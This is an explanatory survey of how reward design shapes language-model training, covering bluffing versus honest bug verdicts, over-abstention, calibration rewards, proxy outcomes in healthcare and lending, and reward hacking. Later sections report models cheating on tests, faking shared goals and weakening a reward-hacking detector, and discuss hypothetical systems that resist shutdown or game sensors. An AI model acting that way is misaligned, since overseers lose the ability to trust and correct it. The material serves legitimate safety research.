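Tests can prove that a program has a bug, but not that it has none. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), Bottman and Oblomkov examine how this asymmetry affects training. Their models read a short Python function and a description of its purpose, then judged the function CORRECT or BUGGY. A BUGGY verdict had to include a counterexample, an input for which the function fails. One function was supposed to find the nth term of an arithmetic progression but used n − 2 where it needed n − 1. For the fifth term of a progression that starts at 1 and rises by 2, it returns 7 instead of 9, which proves the bug.

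Half the functions were correct, and the other half had a single change that made them fail. The rewards were:

- CORRECT: b, whether or not the function was correct
- BUGGY with a valid counterexample: r
- BUGGY without one: 0

The researchers had hidden tests that could also have checked the CORRECT verdicts. They left those tests out of the reward so that each faulty function would represent one with a bug that tests miss.

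On a faulty function, CORRECT is a bluff that always earns b. Looking for the bug earns r only if the counterexample works, which happens with probability p, so it earns pr on average. Training should therefore favour the honest verdict when:

pr / b > 1

One of the models, a coding model with three billion parameters, started with p = 0.735, so training favours an honest attempt only if r is more than 1.36b. If r were 1.2b, an honest attempt would earn only 0.88b on average, and training would favour the bluff even though a confirmed bug earns a higher reward than a bluff.

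Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule on two coding models, on primary-school mathematics, and on logic puzzles about whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. In the puzzles, a claim that the statement follows earned b even without a proof. A claim that it doesn't follow earned r, but only if it came with a complete list of everything that does follow. They counted a run as collapsed if the model gave honest verdicts on at most 20% of the cases where a bluff was possible. No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed, but every puzzle run with a ratio of 0.80 or below did.

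They used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, the step that had pushed forecasts towards 0% and 100%. Including that step would move the threshold, and they calculate that for one puzzle model it would fall to r = b.

### Why the check matters near the threshold

Just below a ratio of 1, training makes honest attempts rarer, but it also improves them, because only valid ones earn the reward. The model recovers if p rises enough to bring the ratio above 1 before honest attempts disappear, which is the race in the title.

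To test whether the check causes the recovery, the researchers compared it with a random reward. This reward went to honest verdicts at random, as often as the starting model's attempts would have been valid, regardless of whether a particular attempt was valid. The two rewards were therefore equal on average at the start, but producing more valid attempts did not increase the random one.

At a ratio of 0.95, the share of honest verdicts in all four puzzle runs with the real check fell to between 6% and 48%, then recovered to between 68% and 85% by the end. By then, p had risen from 0.77 to about 0.87, which raised the ratio to about 1.07. All four lottery runs ended with 1% honest verdicts or less. Across nine matched pairs below the threshold, honest verdicts survived in five runs with the check and in none with the lottery. This is good evidence that checking teaches the model something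 that a lottery with the same average reward does not.

The correct functions cause a different problem. CORRECT is the right verdict for them, and learning to give it there makes the model give it more often on faulty functions too. Honesty therefore rises from the start only if:

p̃r / b > 1 + κ

Here p̃ is the success rate on the faulty functions where the model still gives both verdicts, and κ is the relative strength of the pull from the correct functions. For the coding models, this condition amounts to a ratio pr/b of about 2.1 at the start. The pull weakens as the model settles on its verdicts for correct functions, so a run between 1 and 2.1 first drops towards bluffing and later climbs back. These were the coding model's results at the end of training:

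| Ratio pr/b | Value of r | Faulty functions called buggy | Correct functions called correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.29b | 3% or less | – |
| 1.25 | 1.70b | 39%, after falling to 0% | – |
| 2 | 2.72b | at least 60% | 79% |
| 3 | 4.08b | 93% | 45% |

Before training, the model had called 80% of the correct functions correct. At a ratio of 3, the reward for finding bugs was so high that the model also answered BUGGY more often for functions without bugs, and it was wrong about roughly half of them. A second coding model, Phi-3.5, did about as badly at that ratio, calling only 52% of correct functions correct. Leaving the correct functions out of training removed the early drop but made this problem worse. After 30 steps at a ratio of 1.25, the first model called every correct function buggy.

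The practical advice is to start with a high r and cut it once the model has improved enough that the current p times the new r/b is still above 1. The researchers tried this on the harder puzzles, where the starting model's ratio would have been 0.92. A model that first trained with rewards only for valid proofs and lists stayed at least 67% honest in all three runs after the cut. Without that first phase, honesty fell to between 4% and 15%, then recovered to between 20% and 47% by the end.

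That first phase would not work for code because it rewarded only claims that the checker could confirm, and no test can confirm a claim of CORRECT. Starting with a very high r would not work either, given what happened at a ratio of 3. The schedule might still help at a ratio near 2, but the researchers tried it only on puzzles. Their models had at most 3.8 billion parameters, and each result on code comes from a single run.

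They also examined ten puzzle models that had collapsed into bluffing. Before training, they had fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activations to predict whether a statement followed. After the collapse, the classifier's scores still ranked a true case above a false one 92% to 99% of the time. Training had changed the models' verdicts without erasing the information that distinguished true cases from false ones, much as RLHF had done to the shopping chatbots.

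### Rewards for abstention and stated confidence

Rewarding "I don't know" can cause the opposite problem, in which the model refuses almost everything. Bottman and Oblomkov saw this with a model that was right on 70% of the math problems it answered. In both runs with a penalty of about 9 for wrong answers, close to the penalty for Kalai's 90% threshold, the model ended up answering at most 3% of the problems. With a penalty of about 3, it kept answering. A penalty that makes sense for a finished model can therefore make one that is still learning stop answering.

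Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, explain why such a collapse is hard to reverse. Their reward is 1 for success, 0 for an error and a value c in between for a safe fallback, such as abstention. In a maze where a safe square was much easier to reach than the goal, an agent trained with ordinary GRPO and c = 0.4 soon went to the safe square every time. Every attempt then earned the same reward, so GRPO had no differences in reward to learn from.

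Their method, GracefulRL, instead increases:

(1 − c) log(probability of success) + c log(1 − probability of error)

The logarithm makes a success count for more when successes are rare. Suppose c is 0.8 and 64 attempts include one success, 60 abstentions and three errors. Each abstention gets a weight of about 0.013, and the success gets 0.213, or 16 times as much. With the ordinary reward, the success would count only 1.25 times as much as an abstention.

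On AIME competition problems, the most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, while correct answers fell by 3.1 percentage points. If the comparison model answered every problem, it got 20.9% right, while the cautious model got 17.8% right and abstained on about 73%. When the cautious model did answer, it was right about two times in three, compared with one in five for the other model. The cautious model learned to abstain using only the answer checks, without labels for which problems were too hard.

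The logarithm preserves a learning signal, but it also encourages some guessing because complete abstention is never the best policy. For a problem that the model can solve on 10% of its attempts, the formula with c = 0.8 is highest when the model answers 22% of the time, whereas an ordinary reward with the same c is highest when the model never answers.

Another approach is to let the model answer but make it state how likely the answer is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). It subtracts a Brier penalty from the usual reward:

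Reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. The reward for a wrong answer is −0.81 at 90% confidence and −0.01 at 10%. If the model states its true chance of being right, p, its average reward is p², so it still gets the most reward by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The logarithmic score also rewards honest forecasts but would not have this property. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn 0, while an honest answer with a 50% chance of being correct would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, so the model could do better by being wrong on purpose.

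Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions about sets of paragraphs, some of which lacked the evidence needed to answer. With ordinary right-or-wrong rewards, accuracy was 63.0% and the calibration error was 0.37. With RLCR, accuracy was 62.1% and the calibration error was 0.03. In mathematics, RLCR lowered the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10.

The gain was smaller on six kinds of question that the training had not covered. On these, ordinary outcome training raised the calibration error from 0.40 to 0.46, while RLCR lowered it to 0.21. Even after this large improvement, the model's stated confidence was off by about 21 percentage points on average, which would often mislead users who relied on it for such questions.

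Stated confidence can also be used to make a model abstain, by withholding answers whose confidence is below a chosen level. Arora and colleagues compared this method with GracefulRL on two Qwen3 models. GracefulRL solved more problems and made fewer errors.

### Long answers

A long answer contains many claims, and a model can avoid errors by making fewer of them. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, trained two small models with rewards for support, for coverage, or for both. The support reward was 1 if no sentence in the answer lacked support and 0 otherwise. The coverage reward came from a rubric, a checklist of the points that a useful answer to that question should include. The mixed reward was:

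0.5 × support + 0.4 × coverage + 0.1 × preference

The last part was 1 if a judge preferred the answer to one from the original model. The results for Qwen3-4B show how strongly each reward shaped the answers:

| Reward | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Average coverage score | Factual sentences per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| Support only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
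| Coverage only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 |
| Mixed | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 |

The support reward made answers better supported but less detailed, and the coverage reward encouraged the model to add unsupported claims. In early runs with the second model, the support reward shortened answers so quickly that the researchers had to add a penalty for very short ones. Training with the mixed reward improved both support and coverage over the original model, but 73% of the trained model's answers still contained at least one unsupported sentence.

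None of the rewards gave the model knowledge it lacked. When Qwen3-4B wrote biographies from memory, about 10% of its answers were fully supported before training, compared with under 1% after training with any of the rewards. Language models also wrote the checklists and judged the answers, so these rewards depend on models' judgments rather than on outcomes. That makes them closer to RLHF, with models replacing the human raters, than to a proof check.

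### Hallucination rates in 2026

The best models now make far fewer false claims than they did a year ago, mostly because they know more. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a test of difficult factual questions. The test's main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to Kalai's scheme with a threshold of 50%. In November 2025, even the best models scored just above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). In the latest results (Artificial Analysis, *All evaluations*), Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a score of 67, having answered 79% of the questions correctly.

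Those two figures imply that about 12% of its answers were wrong and that it declined or only partly answered the other 9%. In an earlier 2026 version of *All evaluations*, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43 with 67% right, which implies about 24% wrong and again 9% declined or partly answered. The newer model gave half as many wrong answers because it got more questions right, and it declined no more often. On the questions it didn't answer correctly, it still gave a wrong answer more than half the time.

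Artificial Analysis calls that last share the hallucination rate, and it can be misleading by itself. In the earlier results, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model that small knows little, so it must have declined nearly every question it could not answer. Declining those questions is good behaviour, but it does not make the model a useful source of facts.

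Developers' own figures are not comparable with these, and they can change within a day. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI first published a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, then changed it to 2% on launch day. At the same time, OpenAI changed the rate for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the available model's performance.

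### Claims outside the reward

Each of these rewards affects the claims it checks, but an answer usually contains other claims too. A model could support good sleep advice with an invented study and still earn the full reward. The invented study might even raise the reward, because people may be more likely to follow advice that seems backed by research. The developer would need a separate check that the study exists and supports the claim. A program can look up the title, but a person or another model has to read the study to see whether it supports the claim.

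## What happens when the measured outcome is not what people want?

A reward can accurately measure the wrong thing. A well-documented example comes from American hospitals, which offer extra nursing help and appointments to patients with complex health problems. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used example of this software. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

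### Accurate about costs, wrong about health

The program used a patient's insurance records from one year to predict medical costs in the next. It did not use race. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically for extra help. The researchers obtained the scores and later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

| | Black patients | White patients |
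|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions at the cut-off for automatic help | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The score predicted costs about equally well for both groups, but it underestimated how ill Black patients were because hospitals spend less on them than on equally ill white patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poor transport, the demands of work and child care, distrust of doctors and discrimination. Forecasting costs more accurately would not have corrected the error, because the program would still have treated missing care as a lack of need.

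The researchers then trained three new predictors on the same kind of data, changing only the outcome to predict. The table describes the 3% of patients that each predictor ranked highest.

| Outcome predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
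| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three predictors look reasonable by the usual measures of accuracy, yet the last one selects almost twice as many Black patients as the first. The study's best-known estimate is larger still, that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. But that calculation swaps healthier White patients for sicker Black ones using their actual health that year, which no program could know in advance, so the last predictor's 26.7% is a better guide to what a different training target could achieve.

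Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* reports that Optum, the algorithm's maker, called the conclusions "misleading" because health systems also use information other than cost to select patients. Doctors did have a say in who joined the programme, but they corrected little of the bias. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing the ones with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

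The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined health with cost. This change reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same scores, by 84%.

The number of chronic conditions is still a proxy. A patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed conditions, although blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score. The hospital wants to help the patients who would benefit most, and they may not be the sickest. Finding them would require comparing what happens to similar patients with and without the extra help.

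### Loans that nobody made

Recorded outcomes can also mislead because they exist only for some of the possible decisions. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting it at a company that made small loans. The company wanted to know whether a machine-learning system could choose borrowers better than its loan officers. It knew whether borrowers had repaid the loans its officers granted, but not whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

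Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, officers approve 600 of them, and 60 of those borrowers (10%) default. An AI system would have approved 500 of the same borrowers, including 40 who defaulted, and another 100 applicants whom the officers refused. The records can't show whether those 100 would have repaid, so the system's default rate could have been anywhere from 6.7%, if they all repaid, to 23.3%, if they all defaulted.

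Refusing a good borrower is also an error, so D'Amour compares the total cost of both kinds. Let ℓ be the cost of refusing someone who would have repaid, relative to the cost of a default. The difference in average cost per applicant between the system and the officers is then uncertain by:

Width of the range = (1 + ℓ) × share of applicants whom the officers refused and the system would approve

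If both kinds of error count equally, the width of the range here is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 errors per applicant. Per 1,000 applicants, the system might make anywhere from 40 fewer errors than the officers to 160 more. Records from a million applicants would not narrow this range.

Training on the granted loans can also teach a model something false. Loan officers might approve applicants without a credit history only when those applicants make a very good impression in person. These borrowers would mostly repay, and a model trained on data that includes credit histories but not the officers' impressions could learn that lending to people without a credit history is safe.

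An experiment can recover some of the missing information. A lender could randomly give half its officers advice from the AI system. Both groups would then see about the same share of good borrowers, so if one group approved fewer good borrowers, it must have refused more of them. D'Amour explains how this shows which group chooses better, even though nobody sees whether the refused applicants would have repaid. The experiment still gives only a range for how well the system would do if it decided alone. To narrow that range, the lender could approve a random sample of the people it would normally refuse, and accept the losses.

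### A good treatment that looks harmful

Even when every patient has a recorded outcome, the patients who received a treatment may differ from those who didn't. Doctors tend to give stronger treatments to sicker people. In this invented example, the treatment cuts the death rate by a fifth in both mild and severe cases:

| Patients | Deaths with treatment | Deaths without treatment |
|---|---|---|
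| Mild cases | 16 of 200 (8%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| Severe cases | 320 of 800 (40%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| All | 336 of 1,000 (33.6%) | 180 of 1,000 (18%) |

Overall, treated patients die almost twice as often as untreated patients. A model trained on these deaths without data on how ill the patients were would recommend against a treatment that saves lives. Severity confounds the comparison because it affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

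*When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care studies?* (Sjoding, Luo and colleagues, 2015) simulates the problem for patients on ventilators. In one version, the treatment cut the odds of death by 40%. The raw records showed no benefit when doctors gave it about twice as often to high-risk patients as to low-risk ones, and it seemed to raise the odds of death by 60% when they gave it more than five times as often.

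Researchers usually try to correct for this with a score of how ill each patient was, but the correction works only if the score is accurate. Sjoding and colleagues also simulated a treatment with no effect, using a score that 70% of the time ranked a patient who died as more ill than one who survived. Even with the milder confounding, about half of the studies with 1,000 patients found statistically significant harm. Larger studies were more likely to make this error, and with 10,000 patients the share finding false harm climbed quickly to 100% as the score got worse.

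Real records can sometimes give the right answer. *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* (Doutreligne, Struja and colleagues, 2025) used the records of about 18,400 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The patients who had received albumin, a blood protein, on top of the usual fluids were much sicker than the others, with 80% needing drugs to raise their blood pressure, compared with 42%. Randomised trials had found that albumin makes no difference to deaths on average, and the researchers' estimates got closer to that result as they corrected for more differences between the patients. But without the trials, they would have had no sure way to tell when they had corrected for enough.

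### What usage records can teach a language model

Developers face the same problem if they train on records of what happened after people read a text. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) explains that such training produces text *correlated* with good outcomes, while the developer wants text that *causes* them. Suppose people who read advice about hard morning exercise sleep well, mainly because those who look for such advice tend to be fit already. A model trained on these records would recommend hard morning exercise to everyone, including people it would exhaust.

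Users also choose which model to ask. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) analyses the case in which something unrecorded about a user, such as how urgent their problem is, affects both the choice of model and the result. If people turn to the strongest model only when they are desperate, it may appear to have the worst results. Its proposed solution combines outcomes from an experiment, in which users don't choose the model, with simulated answers from the other models. Ordinary usage records can then make the estimates more precise, but they can't replace the experiment.

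Reinforcement learning on fresh outcomes avoids part of this problem. When a model samples several answers to the same question at random, which answer a user gets does not depend on the user's health or mood, so a developer who measured everyone's sleep a month later could compare the answers fairly. But the selective labels problem would return if only the people who liked the advice reported back.

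### Harder training, larger errors

A proxy that works well for choosing between ordinary answers can fail once a model trains on it. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define a "proxy gap" for an answer y to a prompt x:

Δ(x, y) = r\*(x, y) − r̃(x, y)

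Here r\* is what the developer wants and r̃ is the reward. Reward hacking occurs when training moves a model towards answers that raise r̃ and lower r\*. Early in training, high rewards usually go to good answers, but as training continues, the model produces unusual answers that the reward's designers never considered.

Cheating is a greater danger on harder tasks. Suppose a model finds a way to pass the tests without solving the problem in one attempt out of 1,000. On a problem that it solves properly 10% of the time, only about 1% of its rewards come from cheating, but on a problem that it solves properly once in 10,000 attempts, about 91% do. GRPO would then mostly reinforce cheating, and the model could start to cheat on easier problems too. This is another reason to leave out problems that the starting model almost never solves.

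Wang and colleagues argue that automatic checks have this problem too, because they don't evaluate the reasoning behind an answer. But some rewards are harder to exploit than others. A rule that checks whether an answer equals 77 is much harder to exploit with flattery than a reward model is.

### Code that passes the tests

Software tests are among the best automatic checks available, but code that passes them is often not code that people would accept. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model proposes a change to the code, and automated tests check whether the problem is gone. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 of the problems. They decided whether they would accept each change without knowing whether a person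 or a model had written it.

Maintainers don't always agree with one another, so METR also had them review 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided the acceptance rates for AI changes by 0.68. A rate of 34%, for example, would count as 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still on average 24 percentage points below the rate at which the models passed the tests, compared with 35 points before it. Roughly half of the changes that passed would not have been accepted. The maintainers' main reasons for rejecting changes were poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program, and failure to fix the original problem. Better tests could in principle catch the last two, but code quality depends partly on each project's own standards, which only its maintainers can set.

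The study does not show that the models were trying to cheat, or that they couldn't have done better. Each model had one attempt, while a human programmer would normally revise the work after review. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the old human changes, which would bias the comparison against the models. The newest model tested was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025, and METR notes that later models might do better. There was some sign that test scores were rising faster than acceptance rates, but it disappeared when METR looked only at the models that had been the best of their time.

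The benchmark's scores have since also become less reliable. In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI explains that they increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model saw during training, and recommends a newer benchmark. METR's finding matters more for training than for rankings, because a model rewarded only for passing tests gets no extra reward for writing code that a maintainer would accept.

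### From cheating on tests to other misbehaviour

Some models learn to cheat on the tests used to train them, and the effects can spread beyond those tests. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They used extra documents or instructions to teach a pretrained model about certain ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing ones on which these cheats worked.

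As expected, the model learned to cheat. It also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. It cooperated with users who had harmful aims, and it sometimes pretended to share its developers' goals so that they would not change it. When the researchers asked it to work on a program to detect reward hacking, it tried to weaken the program about 12% of the time. Ordinary RLHF made the model behave well in conversations, but much of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

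Three remedies helped. The first was to stop the cheating itself, and the second was to use a wider variety of situations in RLHF. The third, more surprising remedy was to tell the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable in this setting, which the researchers call inoculation prompting. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

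That result helps to explain why the misbehaviour spread. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model that learns shortcuts comes to treat the evaluator as something to exploit, and then does the same elsewhere. Inoculation made a difference even though the model could still cheat, so whether the model had learned that cheating was permitted seems to have mattered more than the skill itself. The spread probably depends on human text, in which people who cheat often do other bad things too.

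The experiment shows that such spreading can happen, but not how often it does, because the researchers gave the model the knowledge of how to cheat and picked tasks that made cheating possible. Inoculation doesn't fix the original fault, because a model that cheats on its tests with permission still isn't solving the problems.

### Can users correct the goal?

Silver and Sutton propose to deal with bad proxies by letting users' feedback adjust which outcomes count. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that this would not make a powerful system safe. He is worried because he agrees with them that future systems will learn mainly from experience.

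"Welcome to the Era of Experience" gives the example of an assistant that improves a user's fitness, with a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. Byrnes argues that if a wearable tracker counts the steps, the assistant would earn more reward by having the tracker attached to a paint shaker than by persuading the user to walk. A more capable system might force the user to exercise and prevent anyone from switching the system off. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward gives the system a reason to pressure or manipulate the user into saying they are satisfied.

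He then considers a more careful version, in which the user's feedback only sets the weights on a hundred or so measured outcomes, and the system pursues the weighted total. He calls the range of possible weights a "100-dimensional snake pit" because he thinks every set leads to dangerous behaviour if a powerful system pursues the total hard enough, so choosing the weights cleverly doesn't help.

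A correct reward might not be enough either. Byrnes considers systems that choose plans using a learned estimate of future reward, which can be wrong in new situations. He compares this to people who avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though it would feel good. They act on their learned values and against the reward. Normally, a bad result would correct the system's estimate, but the correction comes too late if the system has already copied itself elsewhere or rewritten its own reward.

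Developers now deal with such faults by watching what a system does, switching it off and changing the reward. Byrnes expects this to work for a long time, then fail once a system plans well enough to treat being switched off as another obstacle.

Silver had anticipated some of this. On a DeepMind podcast that Byrnes quotes, he discussed the story of a system that covers the world in paperclips because someone asked it to make as many as possible. He said that a system that responded to people's distress would change course once the paperclips began to upset them. He didn't claim to have the answers, and said the problem needed an enormous amount of research.

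This answers Byrnes's objection for mistakes that users can notice and undo, such as a rising step count that leaves the user no fitter. The shopping experiment supports both sides. Ratings became more useful once customers knew more about their purchase, but training on immediate ratings taught even a small chatbot to mislead them. Hindsight helped because the chatbot could not influence what the customer later found out. An agent that controls a user's devices, money or daily life could influence that too, and Silver and Sutton do not explain how to prevent it.

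Byrnes's wider claim, that every combination of outcomes is dangerous, has weaker support. He backs it with examples and reasoning, and no experiment could test it on systems that don't exist yet. It also applies only to systems capable enough to resist correction and free enough to do so. An assistant that can only send text about exercise has fewer ways to do harm. Byrnes replies that relying on such limits means trying to contain a hostile system that keeps getting more capable.

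Byrnes also limits his argument to systems whose behaviour comes almost entirely from reinforcement learning. Current language models get most of theirs from human text, which he thinks offers some protection. In the comments on the post, he called the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 a minor fault that companies would probably soon correct by ordinary means. Another commenter expected such corrections to work in every case that developers test and then fail in more extreme ones. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes adds that current methods let developers state goals in ordinary language, whereas the rewards of future systems will be computer code. Silver and Sutton propose using a neural network as the reward, which might interpret language, but Byrnes thinks a learned reward would only change how a system exploits it.

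Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, described a more gradual danger in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that AI trained to raise what people can easily measure would keep getting better at it, while goals that are hard to measure fell behind. For example, it might reduce the number of reported crimes instead of preventing crime. He warned that people could eventually lose control of where society is heading. That loss of control is a prediction, but Optum's program did in fact do well on a convenient measure and badly on the real goal.

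### Rewarding the steps instead

One way to avoid rewarding good results reached by bad means is to judge the means. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the non-profit research lab Ought, proposed building AI systems from steps that people can understand and check, rather than training the whole system on its final results. It compared this approach to building the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers couldn't launch the telescope a thousand times to see which designs worked, so their confidence came from understanding the parts and the plan.

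"Supervise Process, not Outcomes" (Stuhlmüller and Byun, 2022) gives two main reasons to train AI systems by judging their steps rather than their results. First, many important tasks, such as long-term policy or research, have outcomes that arrive too late or too rarely for training. Second, a system trained on outcomes has an incentive to exploit any flaw in how people measure them, which becomes more dangerous as the system becomes more capable. Judging the steps would let people reject a harmful plan before anyone carried it out.

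In an early test, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained language models on primary-school mathematics by rewarding either the final answer or the individual steps. Both approaches produced about the same share of wrong answers, and rewarding answers needed fewer labels. But to get sound steps, the researchers needed either human feedback on the steps or a reward model that imitated such feedback. Among solutions with the right final answer, 3.4% of those from their best system contained reasoning errors, compared with 14.0% for the best earlier system.

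On these problems, then, checking the steps did little for anyone who cared only about the answer. Sound steps matter more when a user relies on the explanation or when no one can check the answer.

Checking the steps had a larger advantage on harder problems. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people label about 800,000 steps in solutions to competition problems. They trained one reward model on those labels and another on final answers, then used each to pick the best of 1,860 solutions to each problem. The model trained on step labels picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time, and the one trained on final answers did so 72.4% of the time. The experiment didn't test what happens when a model is trained for a long time to maximize these reward models' scores.

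Later attempts to reward individual reasoning steps have had mixed results. Li and Ng found that scoring each sentence against Wikipedia made a model more truthful than rewarding its answers alone. DeepSeek tried rewarding steps while developing R1 but gave it up. It found that steps were hard to define and hard to check, and that using a model trained to judge them led to reward hacking. Its R1-Zero model did well in mathematics without rewards for individual steps.

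A score for the steps is also a proxy. A model can learn to write steps that look sound to a judge but have little to do with how it reached the answer. Longer explanations give it more chances to do this and take a person longer to check.

Having people judge the steps also brings back the limit of human understanding that Silver and Sutton want to remove. A professional grading AlphaGo Zero's moves one by one would have marked down moves that professionals don't understand, including some that won games. This is less of a problem when a machine can check the steps. Lean checks whether each step of a proof is valid, so a valid argument passes even if it looks strange to mathematicians. Nobody has a comparable checker for medical advice or business plans, and judging a step in those areas means predicting whether it will help.

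Researchers at DeepMind have proposed a compromise called MONA, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. An overseer rewards each step according to how useful it seems for the long-term goal, and the system gets no credit for what happens later. The system therefore has no incentive to take an innocent-looking step that will let it exploit the reward later, unless the overseer approves of that step for other reasons. It can still find better steps than the overseer would have, as long as the overseer can recognise their value.

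Byrnes points out that MONA is meant to prevent the same ability that Silver and Sutton want to encourage, which is carrying out effective long-term plans that people don't understand. He says with regret that MONA is too limiting for the most capable systems. For sleep advice, the limit would be modest, because a doctor can usually tell whether a plan is safe even if she can't tell whether it will work. She could rule out dangerous plans beforehand, and the rest could be compared by their measured results.

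## How much human checking is still needed?

A doctor who screens every sleep plan for danger has more to read when the model writes more plans. Measuring how often an automatic checker is wrong takes far less work, because the number of human labels needed hardly depends on the number of outputs. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a general method in which an automatic checker labels every output, people label a small random sample, and the differences between the two sets of labels in that sample are used to correct the checker's average.

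### Correcting a checker with 200 labels

If a verdict is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one, then:

Corrected error rate = checker's rate on all outputs + average of (human verdict − checker's verdict) in the audit

Suppose a checker marks 4% of 10,000 outputs wrong. People audit another 200 from the same source and find 8 errors that the checker passed and 2 false alarms. The checker's rate is therefore too low by (8 − 2)/200, or 3 percentage points, and the corrected rate is 7%. Its standard error is:

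√(variance of the differences / 200 + variance of the checker's verdicts / 10,000) = √(0.0491/200 + 0.0384/10,000) ≈ 1.6 points

The 95% confidence interval is 3.9% to 10.1%. Trusting the checker completely would give a much narrower interval, 3.6% to 4.4%, which is probably wrong.

The 200 human labels alone would also give 7%, with a standard error of 1.8 points. Getting that down to 1.6 without the checker would take about 260 labels, so its 10,000 verdicts were worth about 60 extra labels. Ten million verdicts would be worth hardly more, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the audit. The saving grows only if the checker makes fewer mistakes. In this table, 7% of outputs are always wrong and people always audit 200:

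| Errors passed, share of all outputs | False alarms, share of all outputs | Standard error, points | Human labels that would be as precise | The same, with tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 3% | 2.1 | 145 | 204 |
| 4% | 1% | 1.6 | 261 | 282 |
| 2% | 0.5% | 1.1 | 504 | 522 |
| 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.6 | 2,090 | 2,120 |

In the first row, the checker makes things worse, since 200 labels combined with its verdicts are only as informative as 145 labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by adjusting how much weight the verdicts get. The best weight is about 0.18 in the first row and about 0.69 in the second.

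The last row is too optimistic for a single audit. A checker that is wrong on 0.5% of outputs would make no mistakes in 37% of 200-output audits, and the formula would then treat it as perfect. If an audit of 200 outputs finds no missed errors, we can be 95% confident only that the checker misses errors in less than about 1.5% of such outputs.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on data that scientists had already labelled. One test asked whether chemical modifications of proteins are more common in regions without a fixed structure. Answering this took 799 labels without predictions and 316 with predictions from AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure program. Showing that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms took 189 labels instead of 449. The saving was smaller for a question about gene activity, which took 764 labels instead of 900. Treating the predictions as measurements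 gave an interval that missed the true value in every application. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) checked the method separately and found that its intervals were valid, while an earlier way of correcting predictions gave valid intervals only under very strong assumptions.

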